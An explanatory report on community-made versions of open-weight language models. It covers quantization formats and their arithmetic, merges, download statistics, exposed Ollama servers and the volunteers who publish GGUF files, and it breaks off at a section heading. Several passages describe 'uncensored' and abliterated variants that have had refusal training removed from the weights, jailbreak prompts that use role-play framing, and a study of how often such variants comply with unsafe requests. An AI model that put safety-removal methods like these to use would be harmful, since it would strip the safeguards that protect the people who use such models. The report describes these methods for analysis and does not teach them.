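# Community-made quantizations, merges and "uncensored" variants: the open models people actually run

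## What is a third-party variant of an open model?

A third-party variant of an open model is a file that someone other than the developer has made from the developer's original weights and published. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a developer sets by training. A small language model has a few billion of them, and together with a fairly short program that does the arithmetic, they make up the whole model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the French company Mistral. Their licences tend to permit much more than use. The one on the page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lets people copy the model, modify it and share what they make from it, under some conditions, and many people do.

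Most developers put a model through safety training before releasing it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its scores are used to train the first model. Direct preference optimization skips the second model and adjusts the parameters directly from examples of better and worse answers. Users notice safety training mostly when the model refuses a request, such as one for help with a fraud. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so any change to them may also change the refusals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also add filters and monitor for abuse, but these safeguards don't come with the downloaded weights.

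Most of these files sit on a model hub, a site that hosts models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which by its own count had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*). Each model there has a repository, a folder under somebody's account with the files, a description page and usually a licence. One repository may offer the same model in a dozen sizes. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but doesn't publish how many people use it, so downloads are only a rough measure of use. Sokhansanj points out that downloading a model again for a new machine raises the count, while a stored copy can run indefinitely without adding to it. People who run models at home also use a second hub, the library kept by the makers of Ollama, a popular free app for running models.

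### Why people do not run the original file

The reason is that the size of a model's file determines whether a given computer can run it. Ollama and its main rival among desktop apps, LM Studio, both use llama.cpp, an open-source program, to run models. It loads the whole model into memory, so a model needs as much memory as it takes up on disk, according to the documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool.

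Llama 3.1 8B has about 8.03 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the usual precision for a published model, the sum is

8.03 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 16.1 GB.

Quantization means storing the parameters with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. A very common setting, Q4_K_M, stores most parameters in about 4.5 bits and some in more, and for this model the average comes to 4.89:

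8.03 billion × 4.89 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 4.9 GB.

A common laptop has 16 GB of memory, which the model has to share with the operating system and other open programs. Many graphics cards have 8 or 12 GB. The 16-bit file fits on none of these, and an 8-bit copy, at about 8.5 GB, is slightly too big for an 8 GB card. The Q4_K_M copy fits on all of them, with some room left for the conversation, which also takes memory. A rule of thumb on the repository page of 6block's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* is to pick a file 1 to 2 GB smaller than the card's memory if speed matters most. A model of 70 billion parameters doesn't fit on any of this hardware, since it takes 43.1 GB even at Q4_K_M.

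The smaller version also runs faster. In the llama.cpp developers' published measurements, the 8B model produced about 29 tokens (word fragments) a second at 16 bits and about 72 at Q4_K_M. Their documentation also compares an "original size" of 32.1 GB with 4.9 GB for the quantized file, but the 32.1 GB figure counts 32 bits per parameter, so it is double the size of the 16-bit file.

Quantization sacrifices some accuracy because fewer bits mean coarser rounding. The size of this loss has been studied less than quantization's wide use would suggest. Kurt (2026) writes in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* that most llama.cpp deployments rely on quantized files, but that the formats were developed through GitHub discussions and code contributions, without formal descriptions or peer-reviewed tests, and that advice on choosing one is largely anecdotal.

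These quantized copies nearly always come as GGUF files. GGUF is the single-file format that llama.cpp and the apps around it read, and LM Studio's short announcement *Today we're starting a new initiative* calls it the "de-facto standard" for compressed weights. GGUF files can also hold unquantized weights, although people often use "GGUF" and "quantized" as synonyms. For example, codebasic's *Qwen3-8B-GGUF* repository has both a 16-bit GGUF file of 16.4 GB and a 2-bit one of 3.28 GB.

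Ollama does not shrink, or quantize, GGUF models that users import. According to its documentation, users have to do this beforehand with a tool such as llama.cpp's. Few need to, because someone else has generally done it soon after the model's release. When Mistral released its Small 3.2 model in June 2025, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison looked for a version to run on his Mac. He noted that there were no quantizations yet a couple of hours after the release, but he was sure they would appear soon (Willison, 2025).

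### Who made the file on the laptop?

Suppose someone with a 16 GB laptop wants to run Qwen3 8B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained.

Ollama users download a model by typing a short command with its name. On its library page for *qwen3:8b*, Ollama describes Qwen's model and repeats Qwen's account of the family's benchmark performance. The downloaded file is a 5.2 GB Q4_K_M quantization, less than a third the size of the 16-bit version. Qwen made the model and Ollama published the file, but Ollama does not say on the page who quantized it.

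Users can also run models from Hugging Face in Ollama. According to a Hugging Face guide, Ollama can run any public GGUF file on the hub with a single command, and there were 45,000 of these files when the guide came out. The guide names two community accounts as example sources. The maker is then whoever owns the repository, and the user chooses that person, knowingly or not, by typing the address.

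In LM Studio, users find models through a search box instead of a command. According to Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio*, the user opens a list of quantizations for the chosen model, and the app highlights the one it recommends for the machine. One likely result is a file from LM Studio's community account. Its description page, LM Studio's *Qwen3 8B GGUF*, is unusually clear about who did what. Qwen created the model, the account bartowski quantized it with a particular release of llama.cpp, and LM Studio uploaded it. In a long disclaimer on the same page, LM Studio states that it "may not monitor or control" such models, takes no responsibility for them, and leaves the user liable for any damage.

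A model's output also depends on its chat template, a text pattern stored with the model that turns a conversation into the kind of input the model was trained on. The template can go wrong after the quantizer has finished. In a forum thread titled *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user complained that a volunteer's copy of Google's Gemma 4 reached Ollama with a short generic template in place of the full one. Someone replied that the fault was probably in the layer through which Hugging Face passes files to Ollama, and probably not the quantizer's. This is only one forum diagnosis, and it assumes the user inspected the file correctly, but it suggests that outsiders other than the quantizer can also affect the result.

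Some developers publish official quantizations, smaller copies they make of their own models, as an alternative to third-party ones. Qwen publishes GGUF files of Qwen3 8B in five versions, from Q4_K_M up to 8 bits. IBM also publishes GGUF files of its Granite models, using an automated process that converts only models from its own Granite account. However, developers do not necessarily direct users to their own files. Qwen's documentation sends LM Studio users to the app's staff picks and built-in downloader.

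| Where the user finds Qwen3 8B | Who quantized the file | Who published it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own repository | Qwen | Qwen |
| LM Studio's community account | bartowski | LM Studio |
| Ollama's library | not stated | Ollama |
| A volunteer's repository, such as 6block's | usually the account's owner | the account's owner |

The distinction between volunteers and app makers is not always clear. The Hugging Face profile of bartowski gives the title "official model curator for LM Studio", and the same account publishes quantizations of many other people's models under its own name. By contrast, the maker of *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, a copy of a 2026 model, labels it a "Community quantization" and adds that the Qwen team has not endorsed it. Ollama's site also hosts volunteer uploads alongside its library, and one account there offers Llama 3.1 8B in 41 versions. Hugging Face's analysts conclude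 that individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now "steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run".

### Plain quantizations, merges and uncensored variants

Every file so far has been a plain quantization, which is the same model with its parameters rounded. The maker wants it to behave like the original, and any difference is an unintended effect of the rounding.

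A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, usually without any training. The maker wants something new, perhaps a model that writes better fiction than any of its parent models. Because no developer trained that exact set of parameters, a merge can be compared with its parents but not with an original.

An uncensored variant is a model that someone has deliberately altered to refuse fewer requests. Some makers train the model further, while others use abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress refusal without ordinary retraining. Makers are mostly open about the change and often include "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name.

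(People also train open models further for ordinary purposes such as legal or medical work. That makes third-party variants as well, but with aims and problems of their own, and they matter for local chat models mainly as ingredients of merges.)

The categories describe what someone did to the weights, and all of them can apply to one file. For example, a hobbyist might merge a story-writing model with an abliterated one. A second person quantizes the merge to Q4_K_M, and a third repackages that copy by converting it to another format and republishing it. The file is now a quantized copy of a merge that includes an uncensored model, and four or five parties have worked on it, counting the original developer. Its name may mention only the merge and the bit width.

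Shorter chains turn up in everyday use. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *BUG: can't fetch certain GGUFs*, a user complains about trouble getting one version of bartowski's quantization of an "ablated" Llama 3.3 70B into Ollama. "Ablated" is a label that suggests the model's refusals were suppressed. Meta trained the model, someone edited it, and bartowski shrank the result. Calling the file just "a quantization" would be accurate but would leave out the edit, which matters most. This overlap is common. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models with signs of safety removal and reports finding 8,608 repositories, more than half of which used GGUF packaging.

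Such a chain of models is called a lineage, and Hugging Face displays part of it as a "model tree". On the page for *Qwen3-4B-GGUF*, an upload by the organization behind llama.cpp, the tree runs from Qwen's small base model to the version that Qwen trained for chat, and then to 185 quantized copies.

Making a variant is different from jailbreaking, though news reports sometimes confuse the two. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unaltered model to give an answer it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play or putting it in code. It works on one conversation at a time and takes some skill, and a company that hosts the model can block it. An uncensored variant needs no such prompt because, as Sokhansanj stresses, the change is permanent and lies in the weights, so every copy of the file includes it. System prompts fall in between. An Ollama user can attach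 one to a model as a standing instruction that it receives before every conversation, which can change its behaviour quite a lot without changing any parameters.

### Which model do the safety results describe?

When a developer reports how often its model refuses dangerous requests, it has normally tested the original weights, and even an official quantization differs from those. For benchmark results, Qwen's page for its GGUF files refers readers to a blog post about the Qwen3 models in general. The same page recommends a particular setting to stop quantized models from repeating themselves, so Qwen expects them to behave a little differently from the originals. Outsiders who test quantizations do not always check refusals either. Kurt compared 13 quantizations of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness, but not on whether they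 still refused what the original model refused.

The developer's safety results clearly no longer apply to uncensored variants. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified ones, as the modifications were meant to achieve. It is harder to judge a plain Q4_K_M copy, which is far more common. Its maker meant to change nothing, and the person who downloads it has every reason to think of it as the developer's model. Whether the developer's safety results hold for that copy, or for a merge whose parents were each tested separately, has to be tested for each kind of file.

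## How much of local use runs on third-party files?

There is no register of the model files people use on their own computers, because local use doesn't have to be reported. Anyone who claims that most local users run third-party variants has to infer it from how many variants the hubs host, how often people download them, or which models are found on machines left open to the internet. This evidence is fairly good for quantizations but limited for merges and uncensored variants. Most of it also depends on what counts as a download.

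### How Hugging Face counts downloads

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that Hugging Face counts a download when its servers receive a request for a designated file, such as a model's configuration file, so that a large model stored in many pieces isn't counted many times. Requests for information about the file also count, as do automated requests and repeat requests by the same person.

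Programs make many of these download requests. A very popular model on the hub, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into lists of numbers for use in search and can't hold a conversation. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, but only 5,156 people had ever marked it as a favourite. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the hub's history, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. A third-party variant's share of all downloads is therefore a poor measure of its share of home chat use, because most downloads are for other purposes.

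The most careful count comes from Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. The raw count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone was almost as high in just seven months of 2026.

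Even this method lets some automated traffic through. For example, vLLM, a program for running models on servers, downloads a small, old Meta model during automatic tests of its code, though hardly anyone uses it for anything else. In many of their analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They still call downloads a proxy for use, better suited to broad trends than to precise shares.

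Hugging Face's figures don't include downloads from other sources, such as Ollama's library or ModelScope, a hub run by Alibaba. This may partly explain why Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen, while Hugging Face counts 2.045 billion for 2026, as reported in The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The two figures may also cover different periods.

Downloads are also hard to attribute. An analyst can count a download of LM Studio's copy of Qwen3 8B for either LM Studio or Qwen. Longpre and colleagues use both methods in different parts of their paper. In their charts of developers' shares over time, they credit the original developer, so a third-party copy of a Qwen model counts as Qwen's.

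Counts of leading models have a similar gap. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 "mainline" models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. Its download counts include every request for a file, including those from programs. Choosing mainline models suits the report's main purpose of comparing developers and countries, and the report also looks at the number of derivatives. But downloads of mainline models can't show how many people got a model from a third party.

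### Who supplies the quantized files?

Nearly all quantized files come from third parties. According to The AI Wire's summary, Hugging Face's August report, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026), found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Qwen itself had published 54 of them, about 0.2%. Qwen is a useful example because it does publish its own GGUF files, which some developers don't.

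People also build on the third parties' copies. Qwen's models have the most derivatives on the hub, 151,448, and Google's come second with 82,506. According to a passage of the report quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source is Unsloth, ahead of Meta. Unsloth mostly repackages models that others trained, publishing quantized copies and versions prepared for further training.

These counts don't measure how many people use the files. On Hugging Face, 85.6% of all models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Many of the 28,531 conversions probably have almost no users, since dozens of people may convert the same popular model. Qwen's 54 files are under the account where a cautious user would look first, so they could have far more than 0.2% of the downloads.

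The growth figures need similar care. The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories declaring the "gguf" library grew by 464% in seven months, against 16% for "transformers", the usual library for original weights. A repository declares a library through a label, so much of the 464% may come from changes in labelling. Figures from Delangue (2026), the head of Hugging Face, are a better guide to how many new files people are making. In a May post, he counted 176,000 public GGUF models, with new ones arriving at about 5,100 a month from October to February and nearly twice that rate, about 9,200 a month, in March and April. At those rates, the total would grow by roughly 40% in seven months.

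### How often do people download them?

Downloads of quantized models have grown quickly too. To find out what kinds of models people were downloading, Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to label the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all. These models account for about half of all downloads. The table shows how the shares of some groups changed.

| Share of downloads | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
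|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Published by unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Published by online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Merged models | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rise in unaffiliated users' share from about 17% to 39% is weak evidence that most people run volunteers' files, mainly because of its timing. The share had already doubled by 2023, when quantized models made up only 1.1% of downloads, and it fell slightly in 2025, when quantization took off. Longpre and colleagues connect the earlier rise with image generation. After the image model Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of hobbyists began to publish add-ons and styles for it. The most downloaded model in the researchers' all-time ranking, adetailer, helps people touch up faces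 in generated images.

The categories don't fit quantizers well either. In the data that the team released on Hugging Face, the account bartowski counts as a "user", LM Studio's account as a "community" and Unsloth's as a "company", though all three publish GGUF copies of the same family of DeepSeek models. LM Studio's copy of one 8-billion-parameter model had 967,067 downloads by November 2025. So the 39% includes many people who have never quantized anything and leaves out LM Studio and Unsloth, two of the best-known quantizers.

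According to Hugging Face's spring 2026 report, about half of downloads go to individual users and loosely organised groups, and industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. These figures are so close to those in the table that they probably come from the same measurement.

The ranking of individual accounts is much stronger evidence. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, LM Studio's community account had 16.4% of all downloads, more than any other account. It trains no models of its own, yet it had more downloads than the accounts of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. Its files are meant for home computers, so this ranking is about the closest thing to a record of local use in public data.

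Three accounts together had over 22% of recent downloads. One of them, comfy, repackages image and video models for the app ComfyUI. Another, mlx-community, converts models for Apple's chips. Longpre and colleagues describe these accounts as a new layer of intermediaries between developers and users, and compare their role to that of cloud providers.

Neither bartowski nor Unsloth is in the top ten, where the tenth-place account has 2.2%. So the most important third party is an app maker whose users find its files inside the app, and volunteers reach many of their users indirectly, as bartowski does through LM Studio.

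LM Studio's 16.4% is larger than the table's 12.2% for all quantized models because it is a share of downloads of new models only, while the 12.2% comes from the hand-labelled sample, which includes older models.

The table also allows a rough upper limit. Models that generate text made up 20.3% of downloads in 2025. If every quantized download had been of a text model, the share of text models that people downloaded in quantized form would be

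12.2% ÷ 20.3% ≈ 60%.

Some quantized models generate images, so the real share in this sample must be lower. But the sample contains only models that reached a weekly top 200, which leaves out most of the small repositories of quantized copies made by volunteers. The 20.3% also includes downloads by companies and researchers, who often run 16-bit models on large servers. The share is probably much higher among people with laptops, but download counts can't separate them from other users.

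### What runs on exposed Ollama servers?

*Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS study, looked at installed models instead of downloads. Researchers from the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, which scans the internet, to find computers on which anyone could reach Ollama. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. An Ollama server answers a query with a list of its models and their quantizations, so the researchers could see what each host had installed.

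Q4_K_M was on 48% of the hosts. Of all the quantizations observed, 72% were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. A typical host had two or three models, so the shares of hosts and of quantizations are not directly comparable. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts. These results are close to what memory requirements would predict, and they confirm that people run the small files as well as download them.

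The hosts are not typical of local users, however. Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default, and a person who installs it on a laptop to chat with a model has no reason to open it to the internet. The sample therefore over-represents people who run a model for others or to use it remotely themselves, along with people who exposed it by mistake. About a third of the hosts were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. Many were also short-lived. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while 13% produced nearly 76% of the observations.

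This skew may not matter much for bit width. Q4_K_M was the most common format in every group SentinelLABS compared, from universities and large cloud companies to small hosting firms and home connections. Cloud machines can have far more memory than a laptop, so if 4-bit files are the norm even there, they are probably at least as common at home.

A more serious limit is that the scan covered only Ollama. Its command for Qwen3 8B fetches a Q4_K_M file by default. If other models in the library work the same way, the 48% partly reflects that default, and a scan of another program, such as vLLM, might find far more 16-bit models.

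The scan also doesn't show who made the files. The label "Q4_K_M" is the same whether Qwen, Ollama, bartowski or an unknown account ran the quantizer. SentinelLABS ranked the models by family, with Llama first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third, but a family name doesn't identify who published the file either. The 4-bit share of quantizations, 72%, is often the best number available for local use, but it doesn't measure the share of third-party files.

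The share of Ollama use that runs on third-party files depends largely on who makes the files in Ollama's own library, which is unclear from its page for Qwen3 8B. Ollama published that file but didn't develop the model, so the file is third-party in that sense unless Qwen supplied it ready-made. If the same is true of most of the library, nearly everyone who uses Ollama's short commands runs a third-party quantization, but the share could be much lower if developers supply many of the files themselves.

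Most people who run chat models on their own computers very likely use quantized files. The limits on memory, the exposed servers and the downloads from LM Studio's account all support this, and none of the evidence contradicts it. Most of them probably also use a quantization published by someone other than the developer, but confidence in this is only moderate because of the uncertainty over Ollama's library and the missing download figures for official files. The popular claim that most people run the work of anonymous volunteers has much weaker support, since app makers publish many of the files and volunteers' own accounts may well be a smaller source.

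### Merges

Merges are much less popular by this evidence. In 2025 they made up 1.3% of downloads in the hand-labelled sample. Even if all of those merges were text models, they would account for only about 6% of text-model downloads. Merges' share fell from 3.8% in 2023, while quantization grew more than tenfold. Some of that fall may come from image merges rather than chat merges, since image models' share of downloads also fell.

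The 1.3% figure may be too low for local chat. The sample consists of the most downloaded models, and a merge made for a small group of fiction writers would rarely get into a weekly top 200. Annotators could also miss a merge that its maker hadn't described as one, especially in a quantized copy on someone else's account. The server scan can't count the missing merges, because a merge of two Llama models would show up as Llama.

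However, merges would have to be many times more common outside the sample than inside it to make up a majority of local use. We can be moderately confident that they are a small minority. Their exact share is unknown, and it may be high within some hobbies.

### Uncensored variants

There is no comparable figure for uncensored variants. Longpre and colleagues labelled models by attributes such as training method, architecture and licence, but not by whether someone had removed their refusals. An uncensored variant made by further training would count as a model with further training.

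The 8,608 repositories that Sokhansanj found make up only about 0.4% of the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face reported for 2025. Most of those 2 million are unrelated to chat, so the repositories' share of the models people run at home must be higher. Like the count of 28,531 Qwen conversions, a share of repositories is weak evidence of how much people use the models.

SentinelLABS found standard "uncensored" system prompts on at least 201 of 175,108 hosts, about 0.1%. This is a minimum, because the researchers could only count prompts that the servers revealed. It also doesn't measure the share of people who run uncensored variants, since a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged and someone with an abliterated model wouldn't need one. Abliterated models could be on many more of the hosts, listed under the family of the original model.

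Uncensored variants are probably a minority of local use, but any particular number would be a low-confidence estimate. Determining whether they make up 1% or 10% would require a count of model names on users' machines, or download figures broken down by type of variant.

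## How is a community quantization made?

Anyone with a decent computer can quantize a model using free software. The uploader downloads the original weights, converts them to GGUF, often computes an importance matrix, quantizes the model to a range of sizes, writes a description page and uploads the files. Most of these steps take a single command, but the uploader's choices and software bugs can change how the quantized model behaves.

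### Converting the original

The original release of Llama 3.1 8B is a folder. Four large files hold the weights, and smaller files describe the model's structure, its tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) and its default settings for generating text. A script that comes with llama.cpp combines these files into one 16-bit GGUF file. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *GGUF*, such a file contains the model's tensors (its tables of weights) and a standard set of metadata. The metadata includes the chat template and the tokenizer.

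The script works only if llama.cpp supports the model's architecture. Adding support for a new architecture can take several rounds of work. llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example* describes inspecting the original model, converting it, updating llama.cpp and converting it again. Developers then compare the two versions' logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. The converted model hasn't been quantized yet, so the scores should be nearly identical, and a large gap suggests a conversion error. Volunteers usually rely on this work rather than repeat it. If llama.cpp's support for a model is faulty on the day the model is released, every file converted with that version of llama.cpp is likely to have the same fault.

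### Rounding 256 weights at a time

Most of the weights in a Q4_K_M file are in a format called Q4_K, which the developers define in llama.cpp's *ggml quants*, a file of source code. The format divides the weights into super-blocks of 256, each with 8 blocks of 32. Every weight becomes a whole number from 0 to 15, which takes 4 bits. Each block also has a scale and a minimum, both 6-bit numbers from 0 to 63, and each super-block has two 16-bit factors, one for its scales and one for its minimums. To restore a weight, a program calculates

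weight ≈ q × (d × s) − (dmin × m),

where q is the weight's 4-bit number, s and m are the block's scale and minimum, and d and dmin are the two factors. A super-block takes up

- 256 × 4 = 1,024 bits for the weights,
- 8 × (6 + 6) = 96 bits for the scales and minimums,
- 2 × 16 = 32 bits for the two factors.

The total is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. Modular's *block_Q4_K*, which documents a separate program that reads the format, lists the same fields.

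The rounding is easy to do by hand for a block of six weights instead of 32. The simplest method spaces the 16 available values evenly between the smallest weight, −0.31, and the largest, 0.44. The distance is 0.75 and there are 15 gaps, so each step is 0.05.

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 0 | −0.31 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 4 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 0.02 | 7 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
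| 0.15 | 9 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| 0.21 | 10 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 0.44 | 15 | 0.44 | 0 |

Each error is at most half a step, 0.025, but that can be large relative to a small weight. The third weight, for example, has doubled. Some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products.

Q4_K also rounds the step and the minimum. Suppose the super-block's two factors are 0.0012 and 0.006. The step of 0.05 becomes 42 × 0.0012 = 0.0504, and the minimum of 0.31 becomes 52 × 0.006 = 0.312. The largest weight is then decoded as 15 × 0.0504 − 0.312 = 0.444, so even the ends of the range are slightly off.

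One unusually large weight makes its whole block less precise. If the last weight in the table were 1.19, the step would be 0.10 and the errors in the other weights could be twice as large. Because each block has its own scale, the loss of precision is mostly limited to 32 weights.

### Why Q4_K_M takes more than 4.5 bits

A Q4_K_M file mixes quantization formats. According to notes in one Hugging Face repository, it uses Q6_K, a 6-bit format, for half of the tensors in two groups and Q4_K for the rest. One group belongs to the attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, and the other to the layers that process each token separately. Q6_K stores weights in sets of 16 blocks, with 16 weights per block. Each block has an 8-bit scale and each set has a 16-bit factor, so the format uses 6.5625 bits per weight in total.

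For Llama 3.1 8B, llama.cpp's developers measured an average of 4.8944 bits. If every weight were in one of the two formats, the share in Q6_K would be

(4.8944 − 4.5) ÷ (6.5625 − 4.5) ≈ 19%.

This probably includes the output tensor, which produces the scores for the next token. A participant in the forum thread *Quantization of output weight* writes that llama.cpp's standard recipes use 6 bits for it at every size from 3-bit up.

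Other sizes follow recipes of their own. The table shows part of the range for Llama 3.1 8B, using the developers' measurements.

| Label | Average bits per weight | File size |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 3.2 GB |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 4.0 GB |
| Q4_K_S | 4.67 | 4.7 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.7 GB |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.6 GB |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.5 GB |
| F16 (not quantized) | 16.00 | 16.1 GB |

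A quantized file always uses more bits per weight on average than the number in its label. The gap is largest at the lowest bit widths, where a "2-bit" file uses more than 3 bits per weight.

### What an importance matrix does

The hand calculation treats all six weights as equally important, but a model multiplies some weights by much larger inputs than others, so errors in those weights affect the output more. To find these weights, an uploader can run the 16-bit model on a sample text (the calibration text) with a tool from llama.cpp. The tool produces an importance matrix, or imatrix, which the quantizing program uses to store the most important weights more accurately.

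Suppose the third weight in the example, 0.02, is the important one. A step of 0.055 instead of 0.05 reproduces it exactly, because 6 × 0.055 − 0.31 = 0.02. The errors in the other weights grow to as much as 0.025, and the sum of the squared errors roughly doubles. The change doesn't affect the file size, and it is worth making if errors in the third weight matter about four times as much as errors in the others.

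llama.cpp's developers "highly recommend" an importance matrix. Qwen, in its documentation, suggests one mainly for people who find the quantization errors larger than they expected. The benefit is probably greatest in the smallest files, where the steps are widest.

The uploader has to choose the calibration text, and there is no standard one. The volunteer account mradermacher uses about 160,000 tokens, roughly half of them sentence fragments from stories. It can't publish the text because it doesn't own the rights. bartowski's *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of Sailor2-20B-Chat* links to its full calibration text.

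Mradermacher's text is mostly English, and the FAQ in mradermacher's *model requests* gives two answers on whether this matters. The account's owner writes that sparse testing suggests it makes little difference, but elsewhere the team warns that in other languages its imatrix files will probably do worse than "static" ones, which are quantized without a matrix. In more recent tests, mostly on Qwen models, bartowski found that the choice of text had little predictable effect above roughly 4 bits per weight, according to a summary of bartowski's *New imatrix dataset*. If this holds for other models, the choice hardly matters for a Q4_K_M file but could matter for a 2-bit one.

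### Who makes the files?

The mradermacher account began in early 2024. Its owner had noticed that some new models weren't available as GGUF files, because TheBloke, the account he usually downloaded from, had vanished. He quantized a few models for himself, then uploaded them so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work. The account is now run by a small team. One member's computers compute nearly all the importance matrices, and another member took over most of the requests in 2026.

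Users request a model by opening a discussion on the team's page. The team regularly makes 11 static sizes and 21 with an importance matrix, so one request can lead to 32 files. Its equipment is modest. Five of its eight servers have quad-core processors from about 2013, and most of the matrices come from a home computer with a gaming graphics card. For a model with 405 billion parameters, computing the importance matrix took about 20 hours on three linked machines at 16 bits, but 4 hours on one machine from an 8-bit copy. The team noticed no loss of quality with the 8-bit copy and recommends using one.

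Which models get quantized, and how quickly, depends partly on the tastes and spare time of a few volunteers. In the thread *Missing info*, the account's owner told a user that adding new sizes to existing repositories could take one to two weeks. Another volunteer, whose request page is also called *Model Requests*, prefers models for creative writing and role-play. For lack of hardware and time, this volunteer accepts only models of up to 12 billion parameters and sends people with larger ones to mradermacher.

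Companies also make these files. Unsloth released 25 GGUF versions of Qwen3 8B, according to *Choosing a GGUF Model*. The company became well known for a "dynamic" quantization of the very large model DeepSeek-R1, which used less than 2 bits per weight. Ikawrakow (2025), who developed many of llama.cpp's formats, complained that Unsloth got the credit for a technique that llama.cpp already had. He has a personal interest in who gets the credit, but the standard Q4_K_M recipe does already give some tensors more bits than others.

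People who don't want to install anything can use GGUF-my-repo, a tool on Hugging Face that llama.cpp's developers recommend in their guide. The user enters a model's address, and the tool converts the model, quantizes it and publishes the result under the user's account. In at least one version, the tool stopped computing the importance matrix after 60 seconds, even if it hadn't processed all the text, and uploaded the quantized model without testing its answers. *GGUF My Repo*, a page about the tool on another site, lists it as out of order, so it may not always be available.

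Much of the description page tends to be generated automatically, whoever makes the files. A typical card by mradermacher names the original model and the account that quantized it, and copies the original's list of training datasets. Some technical settings, such as whether the output tensor was quantized, appear only in hidden comments in the page source. Cards by bartowski are more informative for ordinary readers. The card for a small Liquid AI model, *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of LFM2.5-2.6B by LiquidAI*, lists the llama.cpp release, notes the use of an importance matrix, shows the prompt format and recommends Q4_K_M to undecided users.

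### Why two files with the same label can differ

Besides the calibration text, the uploader can choose which tensors to keep at higher precision. In the thread about output weights, an uploader explains that he used to leave the output tensor unquantized but now lets the program decide, so his older and newer files may differ under the same label. llama.cpp also has an option to quantize all tensors to the same type instead of using the usual mixture.

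Some uploaders publish their exact recipe. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* lists the format of each tensor in a 584 GB file of a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had released the model in its own 4-bit format, so the uploader changed llama.cpp's code to match that format as closely as possible and didn't use an importance matrix. The file's label, "Q4_X", isn't one of llama.cpp's standard sizes.

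The quality of a quantization also depends on the version of the software used to make it. In 2023, llama.cpp's *Quantization imrovements for k_quants* changed several recipes without changing their names. For Llama 2, the Q4_K_S file grew by about 0.8%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 6.0041 to 5.9138. Uploaders can help people tell older files from newer ones by naming the version they used, as bartowski does for release b10419 in *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of Qwen3.8-27B by Qwen*.

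Uploaders normally quantize from a 16-bit or 32-bit file, but llama.cpp can also quantize a file that has already been quantized. Its developers warn that this can "severely reduce quality", since the second rounding adds to the errors of the first. The finished file would have the same label either way. The program can also remove whole layers or overwrite metadata while quantizing, in which case the result is no longer a plain quantization.

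Two files may have identical weights but different metadata. Incorrect tokenizer settings split text differently from how it was split in training. A chat template may also insert a default system prompt when the user hasn't written one, so a copy whose template lacks it can answer in a different style.

Templates can look very similar and still not be interchangeable. On bartowski's cards, the Sailor2 and LFM2.5 models use the same markers for the start and end of each turn. However, the LFM2.5 format also has a marker at the very beginning and opens a reasoning section at the start of each answer. With Sailor2's template, LFM2.5 would get neither. It might still produce fluent text, so a user could easily blame the model or the quantization for poorer answers. (People can change these fields on purpose as well, but most faults need no such explanation.)

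### Faulty templates and conversions

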